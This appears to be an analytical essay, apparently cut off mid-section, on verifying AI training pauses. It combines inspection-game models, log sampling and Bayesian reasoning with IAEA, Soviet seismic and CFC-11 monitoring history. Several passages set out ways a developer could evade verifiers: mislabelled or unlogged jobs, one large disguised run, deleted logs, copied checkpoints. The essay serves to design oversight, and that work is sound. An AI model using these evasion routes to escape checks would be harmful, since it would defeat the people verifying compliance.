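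Longer suspensions raise the question of how many inspections are enough. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes Dresher's problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler who knows how many inspections the inspector can make and sees each one as it happens. Von Stengel's formulas give the chance that a developer in the smuggler's position breaks a four-week suspension, if the developer wants to cheat once and the verifier has committed to the best random inspection schedule.

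| Inspections available | Penalty equal to the gain from cheating | Penalty three times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

All of the violations in the table happen after the inspections have run out, because the developer complies while any remain and cheats only once it can no longer be caught. With a single inspection and the lower penalty, the verifier's best schedule has a 20 per cent chance of using it in each of the first three weeks and a 40 per cent chance in the last, so 60 per cent of the time no inspection is left for the final week.

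The verifier can avoid this by deciding at random each week whether to inspect, without fixing the total number of inspections in advance. At the lower penalty, a weekly chance of inspection slightly above one half deters the developer throughout. That takes a little over two inspections on average, whereas a fixed allowance of two leaves a 27 per cent chance of a breach. Von Stengel mentions a treaty based on an overall inspection frequency as one possible extension of his model. This design seems clearly better for a training pause, though the verifier's budget has to cover more inspections than the average in case of an unlucky run.

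### What the games take for granted

The 2026 pauses lacked most of what these models require, starting with a known penalty. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stated a penalty for resuming early. If the penalty is zero, the developer's equation gives *p* = 1, so the verifier would have to inspect every week.

The verifier must also be willing to act on what it finds. Suppose it punishes only half the breaches it catches and lets the developer keep its gain in the other half. At the original penalty of 4, a developer that is caught then breaks even on average, so it has no reason to comply even if inspection is certain. A regulator that depends on the developer, or a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, could easily be this lenient.

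Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Inspection could not have shown which of the two readings of OpenAI's September announcement was right.

The models also leave out inspection errors. If an inspection catches secret training only 80 per cent of the time, inspections have to happen in at least 62.5 per cent of weeks, rather than 50, to have the same effect. Avenhaus, one of the field's main theorists, says that his model of ticket checks on public transport gives concrete advice about how much effort to spend, while his arms-control model gives insight into the nature of the problem. He also finds that the best plan for inspections spread over time depends heavily on the assumptions. The percentages for the four-week pause should therefore guide the design of a scheme rather than serve as forecasts.

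### Sampling the job log

An inspector with access to the records will usually have time to check only some of them. Suppose a developer's log lists 10,000 jobs and 50 of them carry a false label, such as "evaluation" for a job that was RL training. The inspector draws 200 jobs at random and can tell a false label from a true one, perhaps by re-running part of each job.

The chance that the first record drawn is true is 9,950/10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,949/9,999, and so on for 200 draws. The product of these fractions is the chance of finding nothing:

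(9,950/10,000) × (9,949/9,999) × … × (9,751/9,801) ≈ 0.36.

The inspector therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of 200, and would need to check about 580 records to have a 95 per cent chance. If the inspector recognises a false label only half the time, the chance of finding one in a sample of 200 falls to 39 per cent.

A careful violator would put the forbidden work into one large job with one false label instead of creating 50 false records. A sample of 200 jobs would include that job only 2 per cent of the time. The inspector can respond by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. If the disguised run used 1 per cent of all the chip-hours in the log, 200 chip-hours drawn at random have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one from that run. The more chip-hours a run uses, the more likely the sample is to include it.

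Checking log entries for false records does not help find jobs that the developer never logged. If the log omits 50 secret jobs and all 10,000 of its entries are true, the inspector will find no false records, whether they read 200 entries or all 10,000. Dresher warned in 1962 that someone might make detection less likely by tampering with the population from which the inspector samples.

Nuclear inspection relies on material accountancy, in which inspectors compare a plant's books with the material they can measure. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how this practice brought statistical decision theory into inspection models. For a training suspension, the counterpart is compute accounting, which inspectors would use to look for missing entries, while using the sample to test the recorded ones.

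### What a clean result is worth

A verifier can judge how strongly a clean result supports compliance by estimating how often a violator would have produced the same result. The verifier can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, to update the probability that the developer is complying.

Take a 10 per cent prior chance of breach, meaning the verifier's estimate before it sees any evidence. The developer files a report declaring that it kept to its pause. Every compliant developer would file that report, and so would 90 per cent of violators. The chance of a breach is now

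(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.09/0.99 ≈ 9 per cent.

The report has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that an independent check catches 80 per cent of breaches and never accuses a compliant developer. A violator passes it only 20 per cent of the time, so after a clean result the chance of a breach is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 2 per cent.

People will disagree about the prior. Someone who starts at 50 per cent ends at about 47 per cent after the self-report and 17 per cent after the independent check. The check is still far more informative than the report, but it leaves a suspicious rival much less reassured than a friendly regulator.

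Repeating the self-report adds little evidence. A developer prepared to lie once will probably tell the same lie in its blog post, its letter to a regulator and its chief executive's interview, so ten statements reporting no breach still leave the chance of a breach near 9 per cent. Treating the statements as independent would wrongly put that chance below 4 per cent. Independent checks can also share a weakness. Two auditors who work from the developer's list of clusters will both miss a cluster that isn't on it.

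The same calculation applies to the sample of 200 job records. If every violator would hide its work behind 50 false labels, a clean sample lowers the chance of a breach from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If half of violators would instead leave the work out of the log, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. The 64 per cent detection rate applies only to violators that use false labels, so an auditor who quotes it should also state how likely the log is to be complete.

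If the independent check wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant developers, a flagged developer has a 64 per cent chance of being in breach. That is a strong reason to investigate, but a poor basis for an automatic penalty.

### When reputation makes a self-report believable

The example assumed that 90 per cent of violators would file a false report. A defender of self-reporting could object that this is far too cynical. OpenAI and Anthropic will keep dealing with governments, customers and their own staff for years, and a proven lie about a pause would seriously harm them. Grossman deliberately excluded such long-term relationships because he wanted the hardest case for honest disclosure.

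*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) developed the economic form of this objection. Customers pay more than the product costs to make, and sellers keep quality high to avoid losing those future profits, as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989).

If concern for reputation deterred all but 30 per cent of violators from filing a clean report, such a report would lower the chance of breach from 10 per cent to about 3, nearly as much as the independent check. Some would-be violators would presumably also keep to the pause, which would lower the prior. The objection is therefore serious, and a company's self-report can be real evidence.

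How strongly reputation restrains a developer depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that a developer's reputation is worth 40 in the units of the inspection game, and that secret training brings a gain of 4. Concern for its reputation will then deter the developer only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. Klein and Leffler's customers discover poor quality by using the product, but nobody outside the developer uses a training run, so exposure has to come from another source, such as an employee who might talk or an inspector who might visit. Reputation therefore makes outside checks more effective but does not replace them.

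A developer's concern for its reputation may weaken when the stakes are highest. If it believed that one more training run would put it permanently ahead of its rivals, it would have less reason to care what they thought of it afterwards.

A developer can build a record of honesty only if someone occasionally finds out whether it told the truth, so repeated pauses that nobody checks don't establish one. Its statements must also be specific enough to be proved false. Anthropic's "several weeks" puts little of its reputation at risk, because hardly any fact that might later emerge could contradict it. A dated list would put much more at risk, even if nobody audited it at the time.

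## Nuclear freezes inspected on the suspended party's own sites

IAEA inspectors checked North Korea's freeze on plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 and Iran's suspension of parts of its uranium programme between 2003 and 2006. Both governments owned the inspected sites and controlled the buildings, the staff and most of the records, as an AI developer does. But the inspectors had their own seals and cameras on the equipment, and many of their reports are now public.

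### North Korea's account of its plutonium

In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its safeguards agreement, which bound it to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material, took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared its material the following month. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites unverified accounts that the declaration included about 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

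Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, leaves liquid waste. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic masses) in the plutonium and the waste depends on the fuel's history, so samples from one batch should be consistent. Inspectors sampled both at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and by July 1992 they had found that the samples were inconsistent. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium also did not fit the history North Korea had given for the fuel.

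Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993). The waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium implied waste that it had not shown. Inspectors could not determine from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The missing waste could have narrowed down the amount of plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, and ten kilograms about 2,000. Satellite pictures showed that North Korea had covered an apparent waste store with earth and planted trees on it. They also showed that another building had a lower floor, although IAEA officials who visited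 it in September 1992 were told by their hosts that it had only one storey.

The IAEA asked to take samples at both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked its right under the safeguards agreement to a special inspection, which can cover extra locations when a state's own information is inadequate. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

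North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, but in May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set rods aside for later measurement. The IAEA called the resulting loss of evidence irreversible. A developer could do similar damage by deleting old logs and checkpoints before an audit begins, so an order to preserve records needs to come before any argument about who may read them.

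### What the freeze covered

The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), signed by the United States and North Korea, required North Korea to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" within a month. In return, the United States would arrange for two reactors of another type and up to 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. North Korea did not have to settle questions about its past production until a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete.

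The freeze covered five facilities: a small working reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors visited in late November 1994 and confirmed that the first three had shut down and that building work on the other two had stopped. From then on the IAEA kept inspectors in the country, usually two or three at a time.

The inspectors relied mainly on seals, which let them see whether someone had opened a valve or door but could not prevent it. IAEA staff also ran 15 video cameras around the clock. Where North Korea would not allow seals, inspectors visited with 20 minutes to an hour of notice. They photographed the unfinished reactors at the start of the freeze and returned a few times a year to check them against the photographs.

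These methods made the IAEA confident that operations and construction at the five facilities had stopped. A shut reactor is relatively easy to check because nothing should be happening in it, so almost any broken seal or moving machine is suspicious.

Checking was harder where North Korea could still do some work. The reprocessing plant contained mixer-settlers, machines that separate plutonium from the rest of the dissolved fuel. North Korea wanted to run them briefly each month to keep the plant ready in case the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched the maintenance runs and made surprise visits in between, but they couldn't be sure the machines stayed off the rest of the time. They proposed sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996 and to installation from October 1998, almost four years after the freeze began.

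In 1998 North Korea asked to build an oil-fired boiler at the frozen reactor's site, using turbines and generators already there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1998) records that the agency did not object, provided that inspectors could visit the building. But when North Korea planned to move a full load of 8,000 fresh fuel rods into the reactor building as "maintenance", the agency told it this was incompatible with the freeze. A developer that pauses a training run might likewise keep preparing its data and code for the restart. A verifier has no clear ground for objecting unless the terms of the pause mention preparation.

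### What inspectors at Yongbyon could not settle

North Korea refused to let the IAEA fit instruments to the liquid waste tanks at the reprocessing plant. The waste was evidence in the dispute over past production, but the tanks connected to pipes that inspectors could not reach, so seals and cameras could not show whether anyone was removing or diluting it. North Korea also refused to allow any sampling at the plant or measurement of the plutonium in the reactor's used fuel.

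North Korea argued that these measures concerned its past activities, a question the Agreed Framework had postponed. American officials replied that its promise of "full cooperation" implied a duty to preserve evidence. GAO found that neither the Agreed Framework nor the later agreements under it mentioned preserving evidence. American officials said they had accepted the delay because North Korea would not compromise on it. They got a freeze that inspectors could check, but the evidence about earlier production kept deteriorating, partly because some of the isotopes inspectors needed to measure were decaying.

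Inspectors also could not confirm that they had seen all the equipment. North Korea said it had made only about half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for the other, although the two had been due for completion in 1995 and 1996. The IAEA could count the blocks it was shown but could not rule out others elsewhere. North Korea also refused the IAEA regular access to support buildings that it said were no longer part of the nuclear work. American officials had no evidence of misuse but thought the refusal set a bad precedent.

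These disputes reflected a disagreement about the source of the inspectors' powers. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement was in force throughout the country. North Korea held that the agreement did not apply to the frozen facilities, where inspectors were present only because the Agreed Framework allowed it. On North Korea's view, the inspectors could do only what the Framework provided for, and only while it lasted.

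North Korea used its control of the sites as leverage. In *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze*, Diamond (1998) reported that in May 1998 it threatened to reopen the frozen facilities, complaining of delays to the reactors and oil it had been promised. When US intelligence agencies found a suspicious underground site outside the freeze, North Korea agreed to a visit on condition that the United States pay compensation if inspectors found no wrongdoing, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

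In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes it possible to build a bomb without plutonium. The IAEA wrote twice to ask whether the report was accurate, but North Korea never answered directly. Eight years of monitoring at Yongbyon had given good evidence that five facilities were idle, but it could not show whether there was a programme elsewhere.

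### December 2002

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) recounts day by day how the monitoring ended. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement still required them and proposed that experts meet to decide which should stay. North Korea answered that the freeze was a matter between it and the United States.

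By 21 December North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut those at the cooling pond, which held more than 8,000 used fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium. Over the following two days it cut seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. On 27 December it told the IAEA that the inspectors' mission had "automatically" ended, and the last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December, 19 days after the first letter.

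The IAEA could then no longer confirm that the facilities were idle, which had been its task under the Agreed Framework. It also could not confirm that the plutonium in the used fuel was still there, which the safeguards agreement entitled it to check whether or not the freeze held. Inspectors call an unbroken record of such checks "continuity of knowledge". To restore it, they would have had to measure the material again as well as replace the seals.

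Still, the monitoring gave outsiders almost immediate notice that the freeze was over. North Korea had to cut the seals in front of the inspectors, and it told them it would restart the reactor within one to two months. The departing inspectors took the cut seals and all the camera recordings, so North Korea did not hold the evidence for its years of compliance. In contrast, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026, and outsiders learned of it 22 days later.

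### Iran's changing definition of "suspension"

The scope of Iran's suspension depended on the meaning of "enrichment." An enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) into rows of spinning machines called centrifuges. A conversion plant makes the gas from uranium ore concentrate, and workshops make rotors and other parts for the centrifuges. A promise to suspend enrichment could cover only the centrifuges, or also the conversion plant and workshops that supply them.

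Iran first made such a promise in the Tehran statement of 21 October 2003, which it agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The European Union (2004) later described this as a commitment to suspend "enrichment and reprocessing activities". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records how Iran changed its account of what the commitment meant during the next year.

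| Date of Iran's notice | What Iran said it was suspending | What remained open or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | All enrichment-related and reprocessing activity, including all work at the Natanz enrichment site, production of feed material and imports | How far "enrichment-related" reached |
| 29 December 2003 | Running, testing and installing centrifuges at Natanz; new contracts for components | Components under existing contracts; feed material |
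| 24 February 2004 | In addition, assembling centrifuges and making components "to the furthest extent possible" | Three private companies that kept making components; feed material |
| 23 June 2004 | Withdrew the February additions | Monitoring of the resumed work |
| 14 November 2004 | Every stage from making components to running centrifuges, and all tests and production at conversion plants | Components for research |

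The dispute over components began with existing contracts. Iran promised in December to make no new contracts, and in February it extended the suspension to existing ones as far as possible. In March it told the IAEA that three private companies would continue because of disputes with Iran's atomic energy organisation. It also delayed the start of checks on the wider suspension until 10 April, citing the Iranian New Year holidays, according to the IAEA (2004). A developer could face the same difficulty if it paused new training runs but had already promised rented capacity to a partner, or if a subsidiary claimed to be exempt from the order.

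Iran and the IAEA disagreed about when a conversion test becomes production. In April 2004 Iran said it would run "hot tests", which use real nuclear material, on the UF6 line at its conversion plant near Esfahan. The IAEA replied that, given the amounts involved, the tests would technically count as producing feed material. Iran answered that it had never promised to stop producing feed material. That is hard to reconcile with its notice of 10 November, as the IAEA reports it, although its December notice said only that no such production was taking place.

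A training pause could raise the same question. A developer may need to run some RL training to test its new safeguards, and with enough chip-hours the test becomes a useful training run. The IAEA judged the case by the quantity of material, and a verifier could do the same with a limit on chip-hours set in advance.

### Seals on some machines and a count of others

Iran told the IAEA on 23 June 2004 that it would resume making components and assembling centrifuges on 29 June, under the agency's supervision. The IAEA agreed that Iran could remove the relevant seals without inspectors present, and Iran handed the seals back in July. By 10 October it had assembled 135 new rotors, which brought the total at Natanz to 1,274.

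Inspectors proposed sealing each rotor after it was tested, but Iran had not agreed. The IAEA wrote that without those seals, its monitoring of this work "cannot be considered effective". Inspectors could count the rotors Iran showed them, but they couldn't tell from a count whether the rotors they saw in October were the ones they had seen in August, or whether there were others.

During the same months the agency had much better evidence about Iran's pilot enrichment plant. A group of 164 linked centrifuges there had been shut down since November 2003. Cameras covered the hall, and all the previously declared UF6 feed was under seal. Inspectors checked the seals and reviewed the recordings every month. The same agency made both sets of findings, so the inspectors' skill explains little of the difference. Iran had accepted seals on the gas and the idle plant but not on the new rotors.

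Iran also controlled some of the inspectors' working records. It restricted their use of cameras and their ability to bring photographs back to Vienna, and it required recordings of its meetings with them to stay in Iran, under IAEA seal. The agency complained that this made it harder for its headquarters to assess what Iran had said. An evaluator who can read a developer's logs only on the developer's premises would have a similar problem, particularly if the developer later ended the visits.

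### The Paris Agreement

The agreement Iran signed with the three European governments in Paris on 15 November 2004 replaced the general promise with a list of activities to suspend. Its text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004* (2004), lists the manufacture and import of centrifuges and their components; their assembly, installation, testing and operation; work on plutonium separation; and "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation". The wording of the last item settled the argument over hot tests, though not necessarily in practice.

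The parties also agreed that the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation". It had no fixed end date and was to last while they negotiated a long-term arrangement, so it depended on those talks continuing. Earlier in the month an Iranian official had rejected an indefinite suspension, according to IRNA's *Iran does not accept "Indefinite" enrichment suspension* (2004).

Iran's suspension was to take effect on 22 November. Nuclear Engineering International reported allegations by unnamed diplomats that Iran was hurrying to make UF6 before then. The claim is weakly sourced, but announcing any suspension ahead of time creates an incentive to rush, and a developer might hurry a training run to a useful checkpoint. A verifier needs a record of the starting position. In Iran, this meant visiting at least a dozen facilities, installing seals and taking a full inventory, according to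 Smith (2004).

*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* reported within days that the IAEA had verified the suspension, except for up to 20 sets of centrifuge components that Iran wanted to keep using for research. That was a small number compared with Iran's 1,274 assembled rotors, but research can improve a design without producing much. Iran agreed on 28 November to put the sets under IAEA surveillance, according to *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2004). Anthropic made a much larger exception of this kind when it delayed pretraining but allowed smaller-scale research to continue.

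ElBaradei's assurance about component production applied to "declared production locations", of which Iran had listed nine earlier that year. The agency had also accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material. But it could not yet conclude that there was no undeclared material or activity, so anyone who believed the suspension was nationwide was relying partly on Iran's word.

There were good reasons to be cautious about that word. In 2003 Iran moved equipment out of a workshop in Tehran and renovated part of the building to keep inspectors from detecting its earlier use of nuclear material there. At another site, Lavisan-Shian, it removed all the buildings before inspectors arrived in June 2004. Iran said it had to return the land to the city. Soil samples showed no nuclear material, but the IAEA said the demolition would have made such material very hard to find, and that it could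 no longer establish what had happened there.

### What survived when consent ended

The suspension ended in stages. Iran restarted conversion at Esfahan in August 2005 and broke the seals at Natanz in January 2006 to resume enrichment research. At about that time, the IAEA (2006) reported that Iran was still giving inspectors access and acting as if its Additional Protocol were in force. An Additional Protocol supplements a safeguards agreement by giving inspectors more information and wider access. Iran had signed one in December 2003 but never ratified it. In February 2006, after the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran stopped applying the protocol and resumed enrichment.

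| Basis for access | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's safeguards agreement (binding) | Nuclear material throughout the country | North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and expelled inspectors in 2002 |
| Agreed Framework (bilateral deal) | The freeze at five facilities | Monitoring ended in December 2002 |
| Iran's safeguards agreement (binding) | Nuclear material, and the sites that handle it | Inspections continued |
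| Iran's Additional Protocol (applied voluntarily) | Wider declarations and access | Iran stopped applying it in February 2006 |
| Iran's suspension (voluntary) | Idle centrifuges, component workshops, conversion | Partly withdrawn in June 2004; ended in 2005–06 |

Iran's safeguards agreement kept inspectors in the enrichment and conversion plants after the suspension ended, because those plants handled nuclear material. It gave them much less access to the workshops, because empty rotors contain no uranium and the IAEA acknowledged that its legal authority was limited where there was no link to nuclear material. A binding duty therefore preserved access to what it covered for as long as the state honoured it. Inspectors had to leave North Korea when it stopped honouring its duty.

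Like Iran's voluntary promises, OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 pauses began without any duty to accept inspection. But Iran invited inspectors to check that it had stopped, and the companies did not.

### What can be sealed in a data centre

Nuclear inspection works because the material has weight and stays where someone puts it. An inspector can count the fuel rods in a storage pond, seal the cover, and later check whether anyone has moved them. A training checkpoint is a file, which the developer can copy without changing the original. A seal on the storage drive could show that nobody had removed the drive since the last visit, but not that the developer had made no copy before then.

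A copied checkpoint can't be trained further without chips, and chips are more like centrifuges because inspectors could count them and seal racks that the developer had switched off. But a developer will rarely want to switch off valuable chips for the length of a pause. It will use them to serve customers, and the verifier will then have the same problem as the inspectors at the mixer-settlers, who knew that the machines sometimes ran legitimately and needed to know how long they ran and for what purpose.

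The physical evidence that cast doubt on North Korea's account also has no close counterpart in AI training. In 1992, inspectors doubted the claim of a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 because isotopes in the waste showed what had happened to the fuel. A job log has no physical link to the run it describes. If a developer altered every log that mentioned a run so that they all agreed, an auditor who saw only those logs might have nothing to compare them with.

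A developer could also restart faster than North Korea, which needed a month or two to bring its reactor back. That delay gave other governments some time to respond. A developer with its chips in place and a saved checkpoint might need only days or hours. A monthly visit could come weeks after training had resumed, so monitoring equipment in a data centre would have to report to the verifier continuously and raise an alarm if anyone disconnected it.

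## Suspensions tested with evidence gathered elsewhere

North Korea and Iran decided where IAEA inspectors could put their seals, and either government could tell the inspectors to leave. Outsiders are in a stronger position when they can get evidence without the suspended party's help. Seismologists listened for Soviet nuclear tests during a moratorium from 1985 to 1987. Atmospheric chemists discovered that somebody was again making CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Former Soviet scientists revealed that their country's whaling fleets had falsified their catch reports for decades.

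### The Soviet nuclear-test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, suspended his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, and the Reagan administration declined to join him. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) recount in *Citizen Scientist* that American officials suggested the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and had no need for more. The officials also suggested that it might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. No instrument could have settled the first suggestion, which resembles the argument that OpenAI's summer pause was mere downtime. Seismometers could check the second, because an underground explosion sends waves through the rock for thousands of kilometres.

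Seismic arrays (groups of linked seismometers) in Norway already covered the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested inviting a credible third party to monitor the Kazakh site. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the American government would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that had to recruit its seismologists from universities.

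NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Time's *Public Squabbles, Private Deal* described the text as two hastily typed pages, short on detail. The American team set up its first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The same day, in the resolution *On building seismic stations* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the project and told its propaganda department to arrange an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. Velikhov later gave von Hippel a different account, in which hardliners objected, Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. Whichever account is closer to the truth, the Soviet leadership let foreigners in because it wanted people to believe the moratorium was real.

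### What the seismometers could detect

The stations formed a triangle 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. The Russian-language *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) reports that they could detect explosions of about 10 tons of TNT, roughly 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet seismologists developed a method that located explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres.

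The team tested this sensitivity by setting off explosions of known size. *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* (Given, Tarasov and colleagues, 1990) describes three buried chemical charges of 10, 20 and 10 tons, recorded at distances of 156 to 637 kilometres. The strongest signals were 400 times the background noise.

But those charges went off in September 1987, months after Soviet testing resumed, and the team recorded them with better instruments than it had during most of the moratorium. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) shows that in November 1986 the stations still had only surface seismometers. The more sensitive seismometers, designed for boreholes about 100 metres deep, were due in January. The stations also missed the first eleven months of the moratorium, for which outsiders had only records from other countries.

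Those distant records were better than critics of a test ban acknowledged. One proposed way to cheat was to wait for an earthquake and set off a bomb while the ground was still shaking. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces a 1979 Norwegian recording in which a distant earthquake overlapped with a 0.5-kiloton test in Kazakhstan. Only the earthquake is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test appears as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, where the earthquake's signal was much weaker.

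Another proposal was to muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Test-ban opponents claimed that this could weaken the signal 300-fold. Amramina and Pilipenko report that an American experiment in 1966 weakened it about 60-fold and a Soviet one in 1976 about 30-fold. *Simulation of the detection and location capability of regional seismic networks*, a study completed in 1990, equates a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion with a magnitude of about 2.5. Given and colleagues put their 10-ton charge at 2.8 to 3.3. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the muffled kiloton's signal would have been two to six times weaker than the 10-ton charge's, but the nearer stations should still have detected it.

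Three stations were enough to monitor one known site, but the simulation study estimated that reliably detecting a muffled one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the Soviet Union would take ten seismic arrays or 30 single stations inside the country. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq faced the same gap between verifying that a declaration is correct and verifying that it is complete.

### Reading the signal

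Analysts could not always tell what had caused a signal they recorded. On 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, there was a small seismic disturbance near the Novaya Zemlya test site, which analysts could not identify using only recordings from the surrounding region. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, used waves that had travelled much further and identified it as an earthquake 24 kilometres down, far deeper than anyone can drill to place an explosive. Their paper appeared two years after the moratorium ended.

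American officials had also misread good recordings. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told the US Senate that the accusation was false and rested on a poor correction for the difference between the two countries' test sites. The rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk absorbs less of a wave's energy, so an explosion there shakes the ground more than twice as hard as an equal one in Nevada does at the same distance. Cochran was not neutral, since he was NRDC's project director, but he could cite a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

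A verifier of a training pause could make the same mistake by judging one developer's data centre against measurements from another's. The seismologists corrected their mistake by setting off explosions of known size in the same rock. A developer could similarly run a few declared workloads while the verifier's instruments record.

A verifier's failure to find a violation is more informative when the verifier can say how large a violation it would have detected. Four nuclear powers suspended testing in a later moratorium. In *Monitoring a moratorium*, Kvaerna and Ringdal (1993) used seismic arrays outside Russia to monitor the Novaya Zemlya test site for six months of that period. Their method, continuous threshold monitoring, calculates the largest event that noise could have hidden at the site at each moment. An auditor of a training pause could publish the same kind of upper limit, in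 chip-hours, on the training it could have missed.

### What the host would not allow

The Soviet military kept the Americans off the test site but let them choose where to put the stations nearby. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), Soviet staff were to run all three stations around the clock, while the Americans would be based at Karkaralinsk and visit the others occasionally. Data from the two more distant stations would pass through a computing institute in Moscow before reaching the network's headquarters. A suspicious government would not have accepted that arrangement without protection against tampering. But anyone who doctored the data would have had to keep the three stations' records consistent with each other and with records from arrays abroad that the Soviet Union did not control.

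The most important restriction concerned recording Soviet tests once they resumed. In July 1986 the Soviet government had not decided whether to allow the Americans to do this. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the government might not want them to measure its explosions precisely. In February 1987, after an American test, Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the moratorium. The Soviet authorities then ordered the team to switch off its equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Cochran had asked Gorbachev in person for permission to keep it running.

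The order signalled that a test was coming, and the team's lawyer, Jacob Scherr, told reporters so beforehand. When the order came again two months later, Scherr said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon* that the same procedure had preceded every Soviet test that year. Outsiders therefore learned in advance that the suspension was over, even though the Soviet Union kept its measurements secret. A developer worried about trade secrets could accept similar terms, under which it may disconnect the verifier's monitor whenever it likes, but everyone treats a disconnection as notice that training has resumed.

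The evidence changed some minds in Washington. The House of Representatives voted on 8 August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, although negotiators later dropped the measure. The administration did not change its position. It had cited problems with verification, but it also wanted to keep modernising its weapons, and seismic evidence had no bearing on that aim. Seismologists from the project told Amramina and Pilipenko in interviews that specialists had already known most of its results. The project's main contribution was to show politicians what seismology could do.

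### CFC-11 in the air

Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and insulating foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators kept leaking the gas, so emissions alone did not prove that anyone was breaking the rules.

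Chemists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measure CFC-11 at sites far from any factory. They also know roughly how fast it disappears: natural processes remove about 2 per cent of it each year, the Associated Press (2018) reported. With those two figures they can work out how much the whole world emits:

emissions in a year = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air.

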